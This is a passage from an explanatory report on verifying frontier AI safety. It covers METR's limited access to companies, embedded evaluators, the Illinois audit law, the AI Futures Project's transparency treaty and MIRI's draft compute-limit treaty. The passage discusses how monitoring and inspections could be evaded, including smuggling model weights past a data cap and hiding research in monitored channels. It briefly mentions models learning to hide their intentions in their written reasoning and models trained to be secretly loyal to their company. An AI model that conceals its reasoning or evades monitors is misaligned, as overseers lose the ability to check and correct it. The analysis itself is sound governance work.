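Ajeya Cotra, who ran the exercise at METR, described its limits on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. METR had to explain in advance why each fact it wanted to publish was closely connected to the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. So her team had to work out the structure of its argument first and then write questions to fill it in. The team could ask about a danger it had already thought of, such as models that reason in a form humans can't read, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on whatever looked strange.

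Cotra's contacts at each company passed the questions to senior staff, lawyers and communications staff reviewed the replies, and METR received what she calls a "Very Official Response". A friend compared the exercise to checking a building's security without blueprints by asking the owner whether he knew of any unlocked doors.

For months, only a small group at METR could see all the information behind the report, whereas researchers who study an open model can ask anyone for help. Many new considerations came up once the companies had finished their redactions and the group could talk to more of its peers. Restricting access this way is a drawback because nobody yet has a settled method for judging these risks, and a small group will miss things that a larger one would notice.

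Cotra would prefer total research transparency, a proposal to make nearly all frontier AI research public, but she expects governments to settle for something more limited that relies on outside auditors. Some of her complaints are about the terms METR had to accept. Companies could let evaluators ask open-ended questions, and a law could require them to. It is harder to avoid having only a small group see the evidence, since most people can't have access if it is to stay confidential.

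### Evaluators inside the companies

Cotra puts some of her hope in embedded evaluators. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the promise as "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo wants evaluators to try to verify or disprove each of a developer's safety claims and publish the results.

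In September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and on 15 October it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. The terms below come from the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*; Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI and Apollo; and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

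| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with desks and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
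| Publication | No company veto on findings; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's embedded team at Anthropic addresses some of Cotra's complaints. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, so the evaluators can learn things they did not know to ask about. But the team remains isolated, since even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work.

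The team may also know less about model architecture than METR did in the spring. METR had relied on that information to judge whether monitoring would work. Anthropic withholds it because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. A source told Reuters that this is a sticking point in negotiations, since an evaluator can need the same facts to assess the risk that a company regards as valuable intellectual property.

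OpenAI's arrangement has drawn more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because staff can tell evaluators what they are missing. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule brings back something like the official response that Cotra described, although Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm a point.

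Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

The evaluators' independence is also a problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Some of Anthropic's partners also have weaker rights than METR. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has the lowest of three tiers of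 access and needs approval to publish.

### The Illinois audit law

All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company can choose who comes in and what they may see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI connects its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, but the accord is also voluntary.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of their compliance. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier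 AI*).

The Illinois law combines public disclosure with confidential reporting. Large developers must publish a safety framework. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), they must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also sets requirements for auditors' access and for publishing audit results, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

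A developer covered by the Act cannot simply drop out of its audit, whereas companies could drop out of METR's pilot. But the audit may be weaker than a good embedded evaluation in other ways. The developer still hires the auditor, who checks whether the developer has complied with the Act. The Act relies heavily on a framework that the developer wrote for itself, so a developer that made modest promises may pass easily. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran every test it had promised and still have no duty to look for dangers nobody had thought to test for.

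A state legislature also has no power to send auditors into another country's data centres. An agreement between the United States and China would require both governments to consent to the inspectors or the equipment, and each would want to be sure the other could not use them to steal its models.

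## The case for making frontier research public by treaty

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, proposes that the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and require companies to publish nearly all frontier AI research. It calls the publishing requirement total research transparency. Inspectors would have less to steal if most of the research were already public. Model weights would stay secret, because stolen weights could speed up a covert project or help someone misuse the model.

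The proposal is part of *AI 2040*, a plan the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The plan is a scenario of what its writers think should happen, not what they expect. In it, the two governments agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. Publication would help because companies that are behind could copy the leaders' methods.

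### Inspected data centres and a public log

Publication would supplement inspections, which Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones, partly through manufacturers' customer records. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Nearly all chips would then go to licensed data centres, where each side could send auditors and install monitoring equipment. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explain that each country would regulate its own companies, but all parties could check what the others were doing.

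The plan separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run approved models for customers. Anyone can send them requests, but only verified model outputs can leave. Companies use research data centres to train new models and run experiments. These are more dangerous because a company could use one to let AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Companies would still own and operate these data centres, on shared campuses where American and Chinese monitors make sure every company's activity goes into the logs.

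Information from the research data centres would go into three databases:

| Database | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Weights, activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs), some training data and some training settings | Nobody directly, including the company's own staff |
| Transparent internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out | People inside the site's security boundary |
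| Transparent public | All information that enters or leaves the site | Everyone |

Members of the public could request anything in the transparent internal database, or pay for an AI system to search it and write a short report, for example on the state of a research field. Capacity for sending data out would be limited, so users would bid for it at auction, and a copy of anything they took out would go into a public database. Outsiders could also rent computing power inside the research data centres, watch a model's progress during training, and run experiments on partly trained versions, with the same access as the company's researchers.

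Ordinary customers would keep their privacy. The plan requires logs of AI use only in dangerous fields, such as chip manufacturing or research relevant to engineered pandemics, and allows some models to run without storing any data. AI systems that do AI research would have to run inside the research data centres under tighter controls.

Companies would no longer choose what went into the public record, because equipment that both governments had checked would log the work as it happened. The record would cover only declared sites, so governments would still need chip tracing and intelligence to look for hidden data centres.

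### What a limit of one megabyte a second protects

The plan caps data leaving a research data centre at about 1 megabyte a second, mainly to stop anyone from copying out the weights. Suppose a model's weights fill 1 terabyte, the size of a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. A terabyte is a million megabytes, so a thief who had the whole connection would need:

1,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

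Alexander writes that getting the weights out over the network would take decades. At the full rate, the network could carry about 630 terabytes in 20 years, so he is right only if the files are enormous or the thief gets a small share of the connection. A small share is plausible, because the thief would have to outbid other users for more, and anyone could look through the public copy and notice days of unexplained data. Hiding the weights inside ordinary reports would be safer but slower, taking about 32 years at 0.1% of the capacity.

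With 1% of the capacity, however, stealing the model would take a little over three years. The plan would hold AI at roughly the level of the best human experts from the mid-2030s until about 2040, so a model stolen that slowly might still be close to the frontier when the transfer finished. So the plan still depends on the monitors noticing a theft in the time the cap gives them.

The cap also leaves other routes open. Weights must travel over a much faster connection to the inference data centres, where their security depends on equipment that lets out only verified outputs. Guards would have to search people for storage devices. A covert project could pose as a customer and distil the model, as Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing.

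The cap does not protect research methods. One megabyte a second is about 43 million pages of plain text a day, at 2 kilobytes a page, and a new algorithm might take up only a few pages. The project intends this and expects almost all algorithms to become public immediately.

### Why public logs would make cheating harder

Suppose a company wants to use a research data centre for a forbidden training run, or for one it can just about argue is allowed. Under confidential inspection, it has to fool a small group of government auditors who may be overworked and whose methods it can learn. If the logs are public, academics and rival companies can study them too. The company can't predict what analyses they will run, so it doesn't know what it has to hide.

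Outside readers could catch many of the violations that auditors miss. If, for illustration, auditors miss one violation in five and outside readers independently miss half of those, only one in ten escapes both. But auditors and the public would be reading the same logs, so if a company had tampered with the monitoring equipment, both would miss the violation. This is another reason publication cannot replace physical inspection.

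Public logs would also help governments write better rules. Today, officials deciding whether a new training method is safe can consult few experts outside the companies they regulate who have access to the latest evidence. Under the plan, anyone could publish an analysis of the method, and officials could compare the analyses. If a company complained that a regulator was punishing it for political reasons, courts and voters could examine the evidence.

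Publication would change companies' motives as well. A company may want to develop models that reason in a form humans can't read, even though they would be harder to monitor, because a rival might do it first and gain an advantage. If every company had to publish its research, each could see whether a rival was trying this, and whoever succeeded would have to share the method at once. Under confidential audits, a company could still hope to profit from the method, so it would have a motive to persuade the auditors that the method was safer than it looked.

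Some cheating would remain hard to detect. The project argues that public records would expose a company that secretly trained its models to be loyal to it. But a company might train in this loyalty through data in the opaque database, which nobody can read directly. Outsiders would then have to find the problem by testing the model. A cheater could also conceal research inside the monitored channels, according to a footnote in the plan. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed to this footnote and wanted an estimate of how much could be hidden, since the plan already sets numerical targets for verifying compute.

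The project acknowledges that a company required to publish its results immediately may avoid research that could make it look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour in its models. The company would have less to fear from confidential inspection, because only auditors and perhaps other companies would see the results. Under the plan, outsiders could rent computing power and run the embarrassing tests themselves, which partly addresses the problem, but they might not think of every test that the company's own staff would have tried.

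### Cotra's support, and what the leaders would lose

Ajeya Cotra, who found it very hard to get open-ended answers from companies for METR, writes on Planned Obsolescence that total research transparency appeals to her because she thinks it would make rules much easier to decide on and enforce. Scientists could discuss the evidence with anyone from the first day. Once they agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could check whether a company was doing it.

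She adds that regulators would have less need to define every borderline case in advance. Many companies, for example, have said they intend not to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, because that might teach a model to hide its intentions, but "too much" is hard to define in a law. If the training records were public, informed outsiders could object as soon as a company seemed to be violating the spirit of the principle. Cotra expects researchers at rival companies to be especially good at this, because they have the most relevant expertise and a reason to speak up.

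But she also calls the proposal "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. Chips account for another large part of that lead, and the plan would regulate those too.

The project agrees that the leading AI companies, and much of the US executive branch, would probably oppose the idea. But it regards part of their loss as a benefit. In its view, a few companies or governments with sole control of the best AI could gain dangerous power over everyone else, and published algorithms would let others catch up. That is a reason for the public to want the treaty, but a company whose main advantage over its competitors is its algorithms would still lose that advantage.

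Companies might also spend less on research they had to publish. One commenter predicted this, and suggested that they might shift to research that worked only with their own data or hardware. The project replied that lower spending on algorithms would be "a feature, not a bug", because it wants most progress to come from adding chips. It said less about the possible shift, which would make the published methods of little value to rivals.

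The preference for chips relates to what would happen if the treaty failed. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a new race could then go faster than the old one, because the world would have far more computing power. The plan would therefore have governments destroy the data centres built since the agreement. Another commenter objected that governments could not make published algorithms secret again. If progress comes mainly from chips, more of it is reversible, but the United States would still not regain its lead in algorithms. A race once limited to a few American companies might restart with dozens of competitors around the world.

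### Whether the two governments would agree

Alexander thinks that China has good reasons to accept. It shares American worries about losing control of AI, and it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The United States has less obvious reasons to accept. Kokotajlo argues that AI threatens its owner in ways that nuclear weapons don't. A country's missiles are very unlikely to turn on it, and a president couldn't easily use them to become a dictator at home, but Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI could make both possible. If he is right, the leading power has something to gain from a slowdown even if it loses its lead.

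Critics doubt that a shared danger is enough for the United States and China to agree on a treaty. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A treaty that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back. Better monitoring cannot solve this, because the two sides not only fear cheating but also disagree about who should gain what.

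Friedman also questions the claim that the two sides would not have to trust each other, because they would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and whoever settled disputes. He writes that China's political system is poorly suited to radical openness and that the American government has much less power to direct private companies quickly than the plan assumes. Congress, the courts and the states would all have a say. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, on which the chip supply partly depends, would make their own demands.

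Alexander and Friedman disagree about how soon the monitoring equipment could be ready. Alexander says it would take one or two years. Friedman, citing the project's own assessment, replies that some of the core work has not started or is behind schedule. The cost seems manageable by comparison. Kokotajlo estimates a few billion dollars for the first hardware and an extra 0.1% to 1% on the price of each new data centre.

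The people proposing the plan don't claim that it is likely to happen. According to Friedman, their individual estimates of its chances range from 3% to 15%, and they see a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox report a range of 5% to 20% for the plan or something like it. According to a Lawfare podcast description, Kokotajlo had already revised his own estimate. Alexander defends the exercise by arguing that leaders would need a detailed plan ready if a crisis made them willing to act, and that rival proposals should have to show that they are better.

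Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as notifying the other side of certain activities, allowing limited access to declared civilian data centres, and agreeing on tests for particular catastrophic capabilities. Some transparency would be useful even without a treaty. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends better access to evidence of how far companies have automated their own AI research, because existing evidence isn't enough to tell whether an extreme acceleration is coming. Governments could ask for this evidence without requiring anyone to publish an algorithm.

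### Four options and how much each would leak

The project compared total research transparency with three alternatives. For the options that allow research to continue, it guessed what fraction of algorithmic progress would leak out:

| Option | What could leave the research sites | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, but not weights or some of the data | About 67% |
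| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, weights bound for inference data centres, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Weights bound for inference data centres; researchers and auditors must stay inside and may not communicate with anyone outside | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nothing, because a ban stops all large-scale AI research | Not applicable |

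Publication would leak only some of the progress in AI, because some of it is hard to pass on. A rival can read about a new architecture and copy it, but a huge collection of training tasks is harder to pass on, and the plan would keep some of the data private anyway. The estimates therefore depend on how much progress comes from ideas and how much from large datasets. Filtered transparency would still leak nearly half, mainly because researchers can remember an algorithm and take it home.

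The project calls these figures very rough, says its members are not security experts, and would like experts to produce better estimates, including of how quickly the leaks would happen. Even the underlying progress is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the rate of improvement in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training, among the big open questions. The order of the three figures is more believable than the exact differences between them.

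Governments should allow less to be published if the main danger is covert AI development, and more if it is that officials will write bad rules because too few people can see the evidence. The project worries more about bad rules, so it recommends total research transparency. It also doubts that anyone could keep algorithms safe from a determined state, in which case secrecy would have large downsides and might fail anyway.

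### What a covert project would gain

In the scenario, a covert Chinese effort would need more than ten years to finish what the leading companies had been about to do in one, mostly because it would have far less computing power. It would have the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The world would have the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, with roughly half of them used for AI research. The open projects would therefore have about 200 times as much computing power as the covert one.

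Published algorithms would narrow the gap. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of ten, and that the project's percentages apply to orders of magnitude, so that a 67% leak passes on a gain of 10^0.67, or 4.7 times. The covert project could then produce that result in 43 days instead of 200. The table gives the same calculation for the other options, and for a hundredfold improvement:

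| Option | Days after a tenfold improvement | Days after a hundredfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 43 | 9 |
| Filtered transparency | 68 | 23 |
| Algorithmic security | 145 | 105 |

This leaves out whatever the covert project discovered itself, and the open projects would keep advancing in the meantime. Still, it suggests that publication is a tolerable risk while algorithms improve slowly but a serious one if they improve a lot. The project's main safeguard against leaks is therefore to have the two governments limit how fast companies develop new algorithms.

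Publication itself might not slow that research much. One commenter thought the plan underrated the advantage of being first with a new method, even a public one. Another described a podcast on which a speaker named Nevin suggested to Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, that compulsory publication might attract talent to the field because many researchers like to publish. By this commenter's account, Dean found the argument compelling and agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would have to depend mostly on regulation, not transparency.

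Regulators might struggle with that work. A third commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics suspect the dataset has made the company's model smarter, but by the time an American agency with 200 staff raises the matter, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. The commenter doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way, and preferred that they restrict chips. Public code and logs would make vague papers less of a problem but would not speed up the agency's response.

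Open-weight models are a further difficulty because people outside the treaty's data centres already have them. A commenter warned that newly published techniques could make these models dangerous. Many techniques may need more computing power than such users have, and another participant guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large scale, but the rest could still be enough to make the models dangerous. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the closed frontier in Raschka's comparison, and under the plan anyone who had downloaded a model like it would also receive the leading companies' new methods as they were discovered.

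## The case for restricting publication so that limits can be verified

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wants governments to ban the most dangerous research and its publication. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. If those methods are published, projects may eventually become too small for inspectors to find. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, would publish nearly all frontier research.

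### What MIRI's draft treaty would limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. MIRI's technical governance team published the draft in November 2025. Its rules depend on how much computing a training run uses:

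| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer shows its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that already exists, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

Many models that existed by mid-2025 would have broken these rules. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because they wanted to leave a margin in case algorithms improved. The coalition's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

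To make the limits enforceable, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a facility that inspectors can monitor. Large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

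The chip limit helps enforce the compute limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that inspectors would ignore, would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, if used efficiently. Someone with that cluster could do a small run unnoticed, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow.

### How better methods wear down a compute limit

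Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they propose limiting compute because inspectors can measure it. The same amount of compute, however, produces a better model each year as methods become more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today will need one-ninth as much in two years, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

The table applies the formula to three estimates of the yearly gain. It also uses MIRI's figures for 16 H100s to show how long the run would take on a cluster that nobody inspects.

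| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until the run needs less than 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 2 years | Never |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^21 | 3 days | 1.7 |

After two years at the sixteenfold rate, the developer would not even have to report the run. At the threefold rate, the run would still be illegal without approval, but a project that once needed two years on hidden chips could finish in less than three months.

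Governments could respond by lowering the thresholds. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree. But a lower threshold helps only if inspectors can find the smaller clusters it covers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

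*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example that crosses this range. If the number of chips needed fell by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. After two more years at that rate, it would need roughly 120.

Eventually the limit would cover home computers. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs. If governments divided the 16-chip limit by three every year to keep pace, after four years the limit would be a fifth of an H100, or at most about two PCs. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

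### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, in models from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives their result more exactly as 2.83-fold a year, meaning the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months. The sixfold row shows a faster case, using the top of the range of roughly two- to sixfold a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

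The sixteenfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and measures something different. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of several levels on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, it takes the models that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median across the levels is 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, is about 60-fold.

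This "catch-up" rate is more relevant to a covert project, which would often be repeating what others had already done, but it may be too high. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that developers are more likely to have tuned recent models to do well on benchmarks, so some of the apparent efficiency may not carry over to real work. Recent models also tend to reason at length before they answer, so part of the saving in training compute comes from using more compute later.

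The data are also thin. As a check, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly. It finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but calls this method quite unreliable. In a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, one researcher gave a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. At tenfold, the compute needed for a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would fall to the draft's reporting threshold in two years.

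It is also unclear whether progress would continue at any of these rates once a treaty had capped the size of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Developers switched from an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as runs get larger. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

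If most progress works this way, some of the gains that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from larger training runs. A treaty that stopped runs from growing would then also slow the progress that erodes its limits, and a small covert project would gain less from the published methods than a large company did. But the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so its estimates for recent models are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude. The researcher writing in Epoch AI's newsletter adds that the paper leaves out gains from better data and post-training, which could help small projects a good deal.

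### The ban on dangerous research

A cap on compute leaves developers free to improve their methods, so Scher and colleagues would restrict these as well. The restricted research includes:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
- methods for spreading a training run over scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute thresholds;
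- better designs for AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them.

Research on training models across scattered chips would threaten verification even if it made no model more capable, because inspectors rely on finding large groups of connected chips. Chip research can also make verification harder, because it lowers the cost of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from better methods, that makes a given capability about 15 times cheaper after two years.

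Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. A division of the coalition's technical body would sort restricted research into two categories. Controlled research could continue if governments monitored it and made it available to the division. Nobody could carry out prohibited research, and countries could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist it. The ban is this broad because a project might divide its work between countries, with a researcher in one directing chips in another.

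Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it necessary here partly because progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of ordinary progress. Governments could prepare for a steady threefold decline, but a sudden drop caused by a single paper could come with almost no warning. An entirely different approach to AI might also need far less compute than current methods, in which case monitoring chips would no longer work.

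### Open weights that already exist

Withholding new papers doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded. Much of the computing behind a modern model is done before its release, and anyone who gets the weights can use the result without repeating that work. Training DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much computing as the draft would allow for a new model. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about six years to repeat that training, but a covert project can start with the finished weights and use all of its chips to improve them. A limit on new training counts only the computing that the project adds.

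Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train as of mid-2025. They accept that governments can't stop people from using the ones with public weights, but think governments could feasibly stop large modifications. Their draft treaty therefore classes any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, which has a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

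The lower limit is harder to enforce. At MIRI's assumed speed, 16 unmonitored H100s would reach it in 73 days and the limit on new models in two years. People could also improve an old model's results without training it, for example through better prompts. The technical body would track such techniques, but it could not take the old models away.

The draft also depends on existing models being fairly safe to run. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures. As of August 2025, they judged that existing models did not seem obviously able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. Developers have released stronger open models since then. If governments sign a treaty only after a model that dangerous has become public, limits on training will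 come too late.

### How long open models take to catch up

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the closed frontier since January. It measured the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found a difference of 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

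The lag between closed and open models is longer for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

These averages may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's overall estimate, the true lag would be closer to eight months. But private tests could overstate the gap if testers use hosting companies that run degraded versions of open models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that both Epoch and the US government's testing centre use simple set-ups without the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

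Whether open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four months or eight matters much more to a company choosing a model than to a treaty meant to last for decades. If developers kept releasing weights while governments negotiated, a covert project would begin with a model only months behind the best one at the time of signing. The lag could still be useful in an emergency, because if a closed model turned out to be dangerous, governments would probably have a few months to stop anyone from publishing the weights of an equally capable one.

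### Whether methods spread mainly through publication

A ban on publishing would slow a covert project only if the project would otherwise have learned its methods from papers. Google published two of the biggest advances: the transformer in 2017 and, through DeepMind, an improved balance between model size and data in 2022. If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right about how much these two changes contributed, much of the field's progress over those years came from methods that anyone could read about.

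More recent evidence points the other way. Closed companies now publish selectively, yet open developers have stayed within a few months of them. Some of the knowledge must be spreading by other routes, such as staff changing jobs or stolen secrets, or else different teams are making the same discoveries independently. The lag alone doesn't show how much each of these contributes, or how much still comes from papers. The AI Futures Project guessed that nearly half of algorithmic progress would leak even if governments had to approve every report.

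Papers are also a poor way to pass on training data. The researcher in Epoch AI's newsletter thinks better data may account for much of what is usually called algorithmic progress, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Distillation can spare a rival some of that expense. The same newsletter gives an early example in which a distilled version of the language model BERT kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train.

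A rule against publishing would therefore leave several other ways for methods to spread. This supports MIRI's decision to ban the research as well as its publication, since staff can't pass on discoveries that nobody has made. It gives less support to a government that wants to keep papers secret while its own companies continue the research.

### How the coalition would verify the research ban

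Violations of a publication ban are easy to detect because anyone can see a forbidden paper, but by the time it is found, its readers already know the method. Secret research is much harder to detect because it may leave no physical trace beyond a few people with ordinary computers.

Scher and colleagues would therefore focus on people. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps only hundreds of them critical to frontier development. The United States and China would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and confidentiality agreements could not be used to silence them.

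The coalition would also look for the products of secret research. Monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence that someone had broken the ban. The technical body could also test the finished models. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP kept improving from year to year, the testers would know that someone's methods or data were getting better.

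Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret effort with many researchers and AI chips. They concede that it might miss a small group working on a different approach to AI with common hardware, but argue that the ban would still deter most researchers, who want to obey the law and keep their jobs. That is reasonable to expect at private companies, but less so when a government orders its own scientists to cheat.

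The draft provides for surprise inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. But the coalition's Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, although a veto would look suspicious and the other country would still have its intelligence agencies.

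Governments would also have to agree on what counts as restricted research. In an online discussion of the draft, one reader suggested tests such as whether other researchers could copy a system into a different field and have it work well there. The reader also worried that a committee under pressure to permit more could draw a bad boundary and pretend it was a good one. A member of the MIRI team replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details.

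### Critics who could no longer publish

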